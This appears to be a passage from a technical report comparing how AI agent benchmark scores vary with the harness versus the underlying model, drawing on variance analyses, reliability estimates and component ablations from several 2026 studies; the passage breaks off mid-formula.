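Scores vary more with how well a harness suits a particular task than with how good the harness is overall, and the estimate of the first effect is far more precise. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a harness that suits the task one standard deviation better raises the chance to 74%, and one that suits it one standard deviation worse lowers it to 26%. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific variation is larger across harnesses than across models. Some of the variation across harnesses may come from bugs that break particular tasks in one harness.

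*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which Srinivasan found a similar pattern for whole agents. The choice of agent explained under 3% of the variation in outcomes, while the interaction between agent and task explained 7 to 23%.

This interaction doesn't distort model rankings as long as all models attempt the same tasks in the same harnesses, because it affects them equally. It matters when choosing a harness for a particular kind of work, since the harness with the best average score may be a poor choice for those tasks.

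### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A ranking meant to cover agentic work in general can also be wrong because a model did unusually well on one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The estimated variances explain the gain. They are roughly 0.61 for the model, 0.27 for the interaction between model and benchmark, 0.13 for the interaction between model and harness, and 0.30 for the three-way interaction. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark in one harness, reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.46. Averaging over nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises reliability to 0.76. The 0.13 doesn't shrink, because a model that suits the harness may do well in it on every benchmark. Running all nine benchmarks in a second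 harness as well would raise reliability to about 0.84.

A smaller set of tasks would often be reliable enough. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks per benchmark would reach a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs.

### How few models ran in two harnesses

Separating a model's ability from its fit with a harness requires running the same model in at least two harnesses. The paper's summary of its data lists 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini but only 26 model-harness pairs, so only two models ran in both harnesses. For USACO, it lists 13 models and 14 pairs, so only one model did.

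The SWE-bench count is surprising because Kapoor and colleagues reported 12 comparisons between the same two harnesses. The counts may differ because the data label the same model differently in each harness, which would lead the analysis to treat one model as two and lose the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues also found a single model with results in both harnesses for USACO.

With so little data, the priors matter. A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible, which a Bayesian analysis combines with the data. Hardy and colleagues used the same broad prior for the standard deviation of every effect, with a median of about 1.9 in log-odds. Because this prior treats model ability and model-harness fit alike, the expected reliability limit for one harness is exactly 0.5 before the analysis includes any data.

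The paper also reports variance shares from a conventional fit without priors, and one can calculate the same limit from them. For a benchmark with three harnesses, the totals give only a range for the number of models tested with more than one harness.

| Benchmark | Models run in several harnesses | Limit with priors | Limit without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 11–22 of 34 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
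| SciCode | 10–17 of 17 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 6 of 19 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 10–19 of 23 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 of 24 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| USACO | 1 of 13 | 0.38 | 0 |
| GAIA | 13 of 21 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 12 of 18 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Online Mind2Web | 10 of 13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The results for CORE-Bench Hard and GAIA hardly depend on the priors, so the contrast between them is the best-supported part of the analysis. The results for SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO depend largely on the priors. The values without priors aren't necessarily better, because a conventional fit can set a variance to zero when there is too little data to estimate it. Neither method is enough to determine whether model rankings on these two benchmarks would hold if the harness changed.

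The priors also increase the estimated main effect of the harness on benchmarks with only two harnesses. On AssistantBench, the harness accounts for 18% of the variation with priors and none without them. This effect counts as signal when ranking systems, so the figures for systems are probably a little high. Without priors, the AssistantBench figure would be about 0.82 instead of 0.935.

TAU-bench has a different problem. The data include its few-shot harness, whose results the HAL team threw out because of the leaked tasks.

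### What the robustness checks cover

Hardy and colleagues repeatedly refitted the pooled analysis with part of the data left out. When they left out any one model, the share of the variation due to the model stayed between 2.8% and 3.6%, and the share due to the harness between 1.6% and 2.9%. When they left out one combination of benchmark and harness, the harness's share varied more, between 0.8% and 3.7%. Reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, mainly because CORE-Agent separates the models so clearly on that benchmark.

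These checks show that no single model drives the result, but they can't replace the missing pairs. The paper says its data don't support causal claims about replacing one harness with another, or precise estimates for the 11 of 13 harnesses that appear on only one benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their estimated ability across HAL and compared the order with rankings on four other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the full SWE-bench Verified. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 when they ranked models by average HAL score. The correlation was higher on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons had only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.

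Testing every model in every harness still leaves the ranking uncertain if there are few models and harnesses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on four safety benchmarks, then used generalizability theory to estimate how reliable its model ranking was. The 95% interval for that reliability runs from 0 to 0.88.

### Why two analyses of HAL disagree

In the pooled analysis, Hardy and colleagues found about a 50% probability that models vary more than harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues used results from the same leaderboard and concluded that harnesses explain more of the variation than models do.

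In the first result, the best estimates are almost identical, at 0.79 for harnesses and 0.78 for models, but the interval for harnesses runs from almost no effect to more than twice the model effect, so the result doesn't show that the two factors matter equally. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the harnesses and models in their data improved the fit of a regression, and they gave no interval. Harnesses could easily explain more than models in this particular collection even if we can learn little from it about harnesses in general.

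Another difference is that the regression holds cost fixed, while Hardy and colleagues don't adjust for it. A model that succeeds by using more tokens therefore gets full credit in their analysis.

The regression also credits harnesses, but not models, with benchmark-specific effects. Hardy and colleagues split both factors into a general part and a benchmark-specific part, which makes it possible to imitate the regression's accounting with their numbers:

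| Share of all variation | With priors | Without priors |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, general and benchmark-specific | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Model, general only | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Model, general and benchmark-specific | 4.7% | 5.3% |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that harnesses matter more than models, as the regression found. If models are also credited with their benchmark-specific effects, the gap narrows in the estimates with priors and reverses in those without, so that models matter more. The choice of how to credit these effects could therefore produce the disagreement by itself, even before the adjustment for cost.

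Scores from another leaderboard also don't show that the harness matters more than the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fitted separate model and harness effects to 20 model-harness pairs from the SWE-bench leaderboard. The estimated effects spanned 37.6 points across ten harnesses and 47.9 points across seven models. The fit accounts for 98.9% of the variation, but it uses 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so a close fit was likely whether or not the two effects are additive. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open-weight models in three harnesses under the same protocol, the model explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the harness 0.3%.

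The two HAL analyses mostly agree on whether rankings hold. Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings on SciCode largely survive a change of harness, and Hardy and colleagues found that SciCode has the second-highest reliability. On GAIA, Hardy and colleagues' estimate of inter-harness reliability implies about a 61% chance that two models keep their order, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 58%.

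## Experiments that run every model in every harness

In 2026, several research teams avoided the problem of missing pairs by running every combination of their chosen models and harnesses on the same tasks. Depending on the study, the model accounts for 3% to 95% of the variation in scores.

### Variance shares on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Each pair attempted 107 tasks three times, which makes 8,025 runs. The tasks come in four kinds:

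- Clinical calculation (32 tasks): choosing the right risk scores for a patient and computing them from a database.
- Record retrieval (23 tasks): finding one fact, such as a dose, in a history of 70 to 100 consultations.
- Data workflows (28 tasks): for example, screening hundreds of clinical trials for those a patient could join.
- Browser work (24 tasks): for example, resolving an insurance denial across several hospital websites.

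The team served every model from its own machines through a single proxy, which recorded all requests. It kept each harness's released settings, except for a few defaults that interfered with the tasks. ZeroClaw, for instance, drops its list of tools after about 11 rounds of tool use, so Wang and colleagues raised that limit to 200. ZeroClaw still came last overall with four of the five models. The gaps between harnesses would probably have been larger with the default settings.

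| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0.18 |
| Retrieval | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.64 |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% | 0.47 |
| Browser work | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 0.23 |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% | |

The harness mattered most for retrieval, where the patient's history is too long to fit in the context window. GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of these questions correctly in ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. It did better in Claude Code than in Codex on all four kinds of task, even though OpenAI developed both the model and Codex.

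Wang and colleagues attribute an average of roughly a quarter of the variation to the harness and the interaction together. Part of that quarter is noise, because the average for each model-harness pair rests on only three runs. The variation between repeated runs gives a rough estimate of that noise. The interaction has 4 × 4 = 16 degrees of freedom and the runs have 25 × 2 = 50, so noise alone should add about 16/50 of the runs' share to the interaction's share. For data workflows that is 12.7 points, nearly all of the interaction's 14.1%. Averaged over the four kinds of task, noise accounts for about half of the interaction's share. With the harness's share corrected the same way, the two together come to about 17% instead of 24%.

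### How one model can change the shares

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger grid without repeats. Its October revision covers ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, mostly from business operations, research, software engineering and systems engineering. The grader checks the files the agent produces and scores each task from 0 to 100, with partial credit. The paper also reports how many tasks earned full credit.

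In the table, the standard deviation measures how much a model's average score varies across the seven harnesses. The range of full completion is the gap between the harnesses in which the model finished the most and the fewest tasks. The last column combines the differences Yao and colleagues report for two groups of tasks.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation across harnesses | Range of full completion | Score in OpenCode minus Goose |
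|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 70.7 | 1.9 | 9.1 | −0.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.7 | 1.7 | 13.5 | −0.4 |
| GPT Terra | 67.5 | 1.6 | 8.0 | −2.6 |
| GPT Luna | 67.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek Pro | 67.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.0 | 2.9 | 7.7 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 65.8 | 2.2 | 6.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | 52.8 | 14.6 | 16.1 | +39.2 |

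The model's share of the variation can be calculated from the mean scores and standard deviations. The variance of the ten mean scores is 27.3 squared points, and the average of the ten squared standard deviations (the mean HV) is 25.8. The model therefore accounts for 27.3/(27.3 + 25.8) = 51% of the variation. The harness accounts for about 11%, and interaction and noise together account for about 38%.

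Most of that interaction comes from Qwen3.8, which accounts for 83% of the total HV. It scored 39 points lower in Goose than in OpenCode, while no other model's scores in the two harnesses differed by more than 7 points. On a separate set of 26 tasks that require multimodal abilities, Qwen3.8 scored higher in Goose (50.9) than in OpenCode (45.9), so its low score doesn't mean that the model and the harness are simply incompatible.

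| Models in the grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% | 0.55 |
| Without Qwen3.8 | 71% | 11% | 17% | 0.32 |
| Without Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 | 31% | 28% | 41% | 0.96 |

Leaving out Qwen3.8 raises the model's share to 71%, but about three quarters of the remaining model variance comes from Gemma 4, which scores 9 points below the next model. If Gemma 4 is also left out, the remaining eight models span only 5 points and the model's share falls to 31%. The estimate of how much the model matters therefore depends on which of the three rows a reader uses.

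Among those eight models, the typical interaction is about 1.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run standard deviations on SWE-bench Verified that are equivalent to 0.9 to 2.4 points on a benchmark of 274 tasks. If Harness-Bench scores vary by a similar amount, noise could account for most of this interaction.

### Whether one harness is best

In the medical study, the leading harness changed from model to model even within one kind of task. On clinical calculation, Hermes led with three models, and Claude Code and Codex led with one each. Most of these leads were small. The 95% interval for the leader's advantage over the runner-up excluded zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task. In both, Claude Code led with GPT-OSS-120B.

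In Harness-Bench, OpenCode scored higher than Goose with six models and lower with four. Its lead averages 4.9 points across all ten models, but only 1.1 when Qwen3.8 is excluded.

The first version of Harness-Bench, from May 2026, ranked the harnesses very differently from the October revision. It covered eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks. NanoBot came first with 76.2 points, Hermes second with 71.2 and OpenClaw last with 52.4. Later papers cite the 23.8-point gap between NanoBot and OpenClaw as evidence that harnesses matter. In the October revision, NanoBot has the lowest mean score in all eight of the overlapping task groups, and OpenClaw is within two points of the best harness in six of them.

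The change Yao and colleagues made to the scoring between versions doesn't explain the reversal. The May score multiplied task completion by a language model's rating of how well the agent had worked, but on completion alone NanoBot was still first that month (81.6) and OpenClaw last (60.0). The models and tasks also changed, and the harnesses may have too, since developers update them often. Whatever the cause, a harness's rank in one such grid doesn't reliably predict its rank in the next.

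**Choosing a harness for each model.** If the best harness depends on the model, choosing one for each model should give better scores than using the same one for all. Taking each model's highest score would exaggerate the benefit, because the highest score is partly luck. Yao and colleagues therefore split the tasks into five parts, chose harnesses using four of them and measured the result on the fifth. They did this five times, so that each part was used once for testing. They kept tasks with the same grading template in the same part, so that nearly identical tasks could not be used for both choosing and testing, and repeated the procedure with 20 different splits.

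| Gain from one harness per model over one for all | Mean score | At least 80 points | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks grouped by identical grading rubric | +0.14 | +0.25 | +2.73 |
| Tasks grouped by scoring structure | −0.14 | +0.31 | +2.53 |

On average, agents earned full credit on about 26% of tasks, so a gain of 2.5 to 2.7 points is a relative improvement of about 10%. The mean score hardly changed. The gain in full credit was positive in all 20 splits, but every split reuses the same runs, so this is weaker support than 20 independent results would be.

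### Harness swaps compared with reruns

A difference between two harnesses means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, October 2026) made this comparison for seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The main results come from the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which were estimated to take more than an hour to fix. Liu and Han expected the harness to matter most on these tasks. The table shows how many tasks each run solved.

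| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Runs of the same model in the same harness never differed by more than three tasks. For four of the seven models, the averages also differed by no more than three tasks across the three harnesses. In an analysis of variance on the cell averages, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation, the harness for less than 1%, and the interaction between them, including noise, for about 4%.

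Most of the small interaction between model and harness seems to be real. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 tasks in each of its two OpenCode runs but only 20 and 21 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives OpenCode a lead of 14 percentage points. On the benchmark's other 445 tasks, which are easier, that lead was only 1.8 points. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on those easier tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses.

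The larger set also rules out big differences in most cases. Four models ran on it, which gives twelve comparisons between two harnesses, and in eight of these the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, even though Claude Code sends far more instructions with every step. The two harnesses also scored nearly the same on a spreadsheet benchmark and a data-analysis benchmark, both run with a single model.

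The result is similar for individual tasks. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Most of the tasks that only one harness solved in the first run were not solved by that harness alone in the second.

This casts doubt on a finding from Harness-Bench. With DeepSeek Pro, Codex and OpenCode had almost the same mean score, but 25 tasks earned full credit only in Codex and 31 only in OpenCode. Yao and colleagues calculate that choosing the right harness for each task could add at most 9.1 points of full completion. But each harness ran each task only once, so some of the 56 tasks may have had different outcomes by luck, and taking the better of two runs in the same harness might have produced some of the same gain.

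Liu and Han also show that an experiment with 45 tasks has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points, while one with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models can work around a poor harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher mean scores vary less across harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Without the two weakest models, the correlation is −0.52, which could easily be chance for eight models. For full completion, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of +0.16 between a model's mean score and its variation across harnesses, so stronger models were no steadier by that measure.

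Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive before running the experiment. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 on 139 GAIA questions from the benchmark's two easier levels, with three attempts per question and reasoning switched off. The three harnesses organise the work differently:

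- ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work between three roles, all played by the same model.
- Planner-then-executor writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out.

The effect of the harness depended on the model (p < 0.0001). For example, the planner-then-executor harness scored 84.9% with GPT-5.5 on Level 1, the best result of any model-harness pair, but only 22.6% with Haiku. Among the Claude models, the harness mattered less for stronger models on Level 1, as predicted. The gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder Level 2 questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

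Other papers often quote the 28-point gap for Opus, but the size of the gap depends on how failed runs are counted. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the software could not process, which ended many runs in the two planning harnesses. Starace excluded those runs and got a 28-point gap, from 56% in ReAct to 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 14 to about 32 points, depending on how many of the interrupted runs would have succeeded.

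ReAct also used a web browser that keeps its state between calls, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The gap for Opus therefore reflects differences in both tools and how the work is organised. Only the comparison of the two planning harnesses isolates the organisation, and it still shows a sizeable difference for some models. Gemini, for example, scored 86.0% on Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

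Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's grid, scored 95.1% on the larger task set in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. That 2-point gap is close to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 1.6-point gap between the same harnesses, but in log-odds the gap is 0.36 for Opus and 0.11 for DeepSeek. These grids therefore don't settle whether harnesses matter less as models improve, because the answer depends on how hard the tasks are and whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

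### Tokens and cost

Harnesses with similar scores can have very different costs. Vats and Golev (2026) report the most extreme example in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once in each of Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench.

| | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
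|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

For the same model, pass rates differ by at most 8 points, while OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for every task solved. (The paper's breakdown of failures counts slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.)

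The factor of 40 is probably too high. At a success rate of 48%, Goose's 28,142 tokens per solved task come to about 13,500 tokens per attempted task. Its runs with Qwen averaged 18 turns, so each turn would have used only about 750 tokens. That is hardly enough for the instructions and tool descriptions, let alone the history, which a harness normally resends at each turn. OpenCode's figure works out to about 26,000 per turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different field than the other harnesses' totals. That field doesn't separate input from output and may leave out most of the repeated input. They acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio robust.

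Differences were smaller but still considerable in other grids. In the medical study, where the proxy counted tokens the same way for every harness, the harness that used the most tokens typically used 2.6 times as many as the one that used the fewest. The highest-scoring harness used the fewest tokens in only 3 of 20 cases. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another.

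Harnesses that cost more to run don't reliably score higher. With GPT Sol in Harness-Bench, Nanobot cost about three times as much as OpenClaw and scored 6.6 points lower. With DeepSeek Flash, Codex cost 38% less than Nanobot and scored 7.4 points higher.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the grids side by side, along with Zhang and colleagues' three-by-three grid. The shares for Harness-Bench, *What Does a Harness Buy?* and Vats and Golev are calculated from their published scores.

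| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Runs per pair | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100, coding | 2 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50, command line | 1 | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274, office and technical | 1 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107, medical | 3 | 58% | 12% | 12% |
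| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 7 × 3 | 45, hard coding | 1–3 | 95% | <1% | 4% |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 139, general assistant | 3 | – | – | – |

The first and fifth rows differ the most, even though both use tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The shares don't show how large the effects are in absolute terms, so the next table gives the standard deviation of each kind of effect in percentage points, or in points of mean score for Harness-Bench.

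| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Vats and Golev | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Yao and colleagues, all ten models | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| *What Does a Harness Buy?* | 16.0 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The two studies disagree mainly because Liu and Han's models varied much more in performance than Zhang and colleagues' did. Liu and Han's models ranged from one that solved about a quarter of the hard tasks to one that solved more than 80%, while Zhang and colleagues selected three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores. The model effect is about 20 times as large in Liu and Han's grid as in Zhang and colleagues'. If Zhang and colleagues' models had differed as much as Liu and Han's and their harness effects had stayed the same, the harness would have accounted for 6% of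 the variation instead of 88%.

**Differences between harnesses.** The three finished products that Liu and Han tested affected scores much less than the harnesses that Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied. Vats and Golev reduced the differences between harnesses further by giving all three nearly the same system prompt.

How well experimenters connect a harness to the benchmark can affect its score more than the harness's design does. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A grid that includes a badly connected harness will show a large harness effect, but that effect is poor evidence of what a user of that harness would experience.

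The evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter more on long tasks, where the history needs careful management. The harness had its largest share in the medical study on retrieval from very long records, and Opus 4.7's gap on GAIA was larger at the harder level. But Liu and Han found almost no overall harness effect on coding tasks that take a person more than an hour. Whether a task's material overflows the context window may matter more than how difficult the task is.

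Which of two harnesses scores higher can depend on the metric. In Harness-Bench, Gemma 4's mean score was 6.6 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit was about 3 points lower. The harness also changed GLM-5.3-Flash's share of full-credit tasks by up to 13.5 points, although its mean score was among the steadiest across harnesses. A benchmark that records only passes and failures can therefore show a large harness effect where one that gives partial credit shows a small one.

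Yao et al. and Vats and Golev ran each model-harness pair only once, so their interaction shares include noise. Noise might account for all the differences in Vats and Golev's grid. The six pass rates there have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the measurements in Bjarnason et al. correspond to a standard deviation of 2.2 to 5.7 points between runs of the same pair on 50 tasks.

Two other benchmarks vary both models and harnesses. *DuMateBench* (2026) tests five agent frameworks and four models on 200 tasks taken from real user sessions, in environments that are deliberately incomplete, unstable or noisy. It concludes that performance in such environments depends on both the model and the framework, but this doesn't establish how much each contributes. In Agents' Last Exam, which Liu and Han cite, scores span 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across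 five harnesses with one model. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because they cover different numbers of entries, and most of the harness results come from single runs.

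## Why a harness helps one model and hurts another

Harnesses differ in dozens of ways, so scores for each pairing of model and harness can show that a harness suits one model better than another, but not why. To find out why, researchers have switched off one harness component at a time and read the records of individual runs.

### Two harnesses with switches

For their medical tasks, Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a small harness with three components that they can switch off separately. With everything on, the model summarises its older history when the context fills up, keeps a plan that it sees at every step, and sees a list of all its tools. Without the list, the model has to search for a tool before using it. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B on all 107 tasks three times in each setting. The table gives the scores out of 100 with everything on, then the change after removing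 each component on its own. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Setting | Model | Calculation | Retrieval | Data workflows | Browser work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | Qwen3.6 | 10 | 88 | 12 | 44 |
| | GPT-OSS | 14 | 72 | 6 | 18 |
| No summaries | Qwen3.6 | +1 | −12* | −4 | −39* |
| | GPT-OSS | −1 | +6 | +2 | −17* |
| No plan | Qwen3.6 | −2 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
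| | GPT-OSS | −2 | −1 | +2 | −18* |
| No tool list | Qwen3.6 | 0 | −14* | +1 | 0 |
| | GPT-OSS | −4* | −6 | −4 | −15* |

On browser work, removing any one of the three components cut GPT-OSS's score from 18 to almost zero, while Qwen3.6 depended only on the summaries. If we treat the two models' intervals as independent, their losses differ by 2.1 to 2.7 standard errors for each component, so the components probably do affect the two models differently, although this is based on only 24 tasks. GPT-OSS's dependence on all three components may also help explain its results in finished products, where it scored 26 on browser work in Claude Code and at most 3 in the other four harnesses.

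Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study for coding, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, which tested Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each model on each benchmark with five ways of managing the context at four window sizes, plus one setting without a plan and one with only a command line, for a total of 176 settings. Using three sizes from one family makes it easier to separate the effect of a model's strength from other differences between developers' models.

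### Tool formats

When MH-Lab hides its tools, the model has to find a tool with a search function and then pass the tool's name to a second function, which runs it. Both models found the right tool but then called it directly by name, so the harness rejected the call. This happened at least once in 95 of Qwen3.6's 96 calculation runs and 86 of GPT-OSS's. At least 98% of the rejected calls came after a successful search.

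The harm from these rejections depended on both the model and the task. On calculation, Qwen3.6 used three times as many tokens for the same score, while GPT-OSS also lost 4 of its 14 points. On retrieval, Qwen3.6 lost accuracy too, averaging 43 rejected calls per run compared with 6 for GPT-OSS. On browser work, GPT-OSS averaged 64 rejections and lost 15 points, while Qwen3.6 averaged 31 and lost none. The number of rejections doesn't fully explain the losses, since Qwen3.6 had the most (79) on data workflows, where its score hardly changed. But few of those runs succeeded in any setting, so the score had little room to fall.

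Hermes, one of the finished products in the medical study, also hides tools behind a search. Turning this feature off raised the number of browser tasks Qwen3.6 completed from 2 to 6 of 12. GPT-OSS used the browser in all 24 of its runs, up from 3, but still completed no tasks. The same setting can therefore greatly affect one model's score without changing another's. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the model call a tool directly after finding it, as Claude Code does.

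Fan and colleagues compared a bare command line with a set of eight ready-made tools that includes the command line and tools for reading, searching and editing files. Models with weaker command-line skills did better with the ready-made tools. Models with stronger skills worked effectively with the command line alone and cost much less to run, especially on terminal tasks, because they could combine several operations in one command. The ready-made tools also prevent the model from overwriting a file it hasn't read, and they check edited Python code for errors. Part of their benefit may come from these safeguards instead of the tool format.

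### Running out of context

MH-Lab limits the input of each request to 65,536 tokens. Without summaries, the history outgrew this limit in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 browser runs and 48 of GPT-OSS's 65 usable ones. Both models' scores fell almost to zero, by about 89% for Qwen3.6 and 94% for GPT-OSS. Measured in points, the summaries appear more than twice as valuable for Qwen3.6, which lost 39 points while GPT-OSS lost 17. When a harness cuts long runs short, a better model loses more points because it starts with a higher score. The effect in percentage points can therefore differ between models even if the harness harms both in the same way.

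Fan and colleagues found the same mechanism in coding. Most of the benefit of managing the context came from preventing these overflows, and the benefit shrank as the window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. One of their methods stored old tool results outside the context and let the models retrieve them, but the models rarely did. The method was no more accurate than deleting the results.

Summaries explain much less of the difference between finished products on the medical tasks. Wang and colleagues deliberately set MH-Lab's limit low so that the models would reach it. The finished products used the models' normal context windows, and summarisation occurred in only 2–5% of runs. Switching it off could therefore change a score by at most 2 to 5 points.

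The value of a summary also depends on how the harness handles a history too long for the context window. With an 80,000-token window, turning off summaries in OpenClaw lowered Qwen3.6's retrieval score from 62 to 44, because OpenClaw ends a run with an error when the history no longer fits. In Hermes, which can trim the history and continue, the score stayed at 83, although on only 23 runs.

Shortening the history can hurt a model if the harness removes the wrong part. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek Flash in Nanobot and found 38 in which the harness had replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model saw it. In one programming task, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its own code until the 46th request. At one point, the harness had let the model's earlier reasoning grow from about 66,000 to 143,000 characters while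 cutting the tool results from about 17,000 to 4,000. This kind of shortening would probably hurt a model that reasons at length more than one that reasons briefly, but Yao and colleagues didn't test that.

### Planning and when a run stops

Without the plan, GPT-OSS's median browser run fell from 176.5 steps to 63, and the model completed almost no tasks. Qwen3.6's runs shortened much less, from 99.5 to 78.5 steps, and its score stayed the same. The plan seems to have kept GPT-OSS working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned.

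Qwen3.6 needed the plan for a different kind of task, calculation. Without the plan, its runs with no valid answer rose from 24 to 47 of 96, and its timeouts doubled from 22 to 44. Its score fell by only 2 points because most of its calculations were wrong even with the plan, so the score alone doesn't show how much less often the agent finished.

According to Fan and colleagues, the same plan in a harness affects weak and strong models differently. It keeps weaker models going long enough to attempt an edit, so they succeed more often, but their runs are longer and cost more. Stronger models mainly use the plan to avoid repeating checks after their edit, so their runs are shorter and cost less, and they score about the same.

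Both studies tested a written plan that the harness shows the model at every step. Removing that plan doesn't stop a model from planning in its own reasoning, so the results don't measure how much planning in general contributes.

### Whether the agent delivers an answer

An agent can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. Wang and colleagues separate the two by writing a harness's average score, for a given model and kind of task, as

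ȳₕ = rₕ × qₕ

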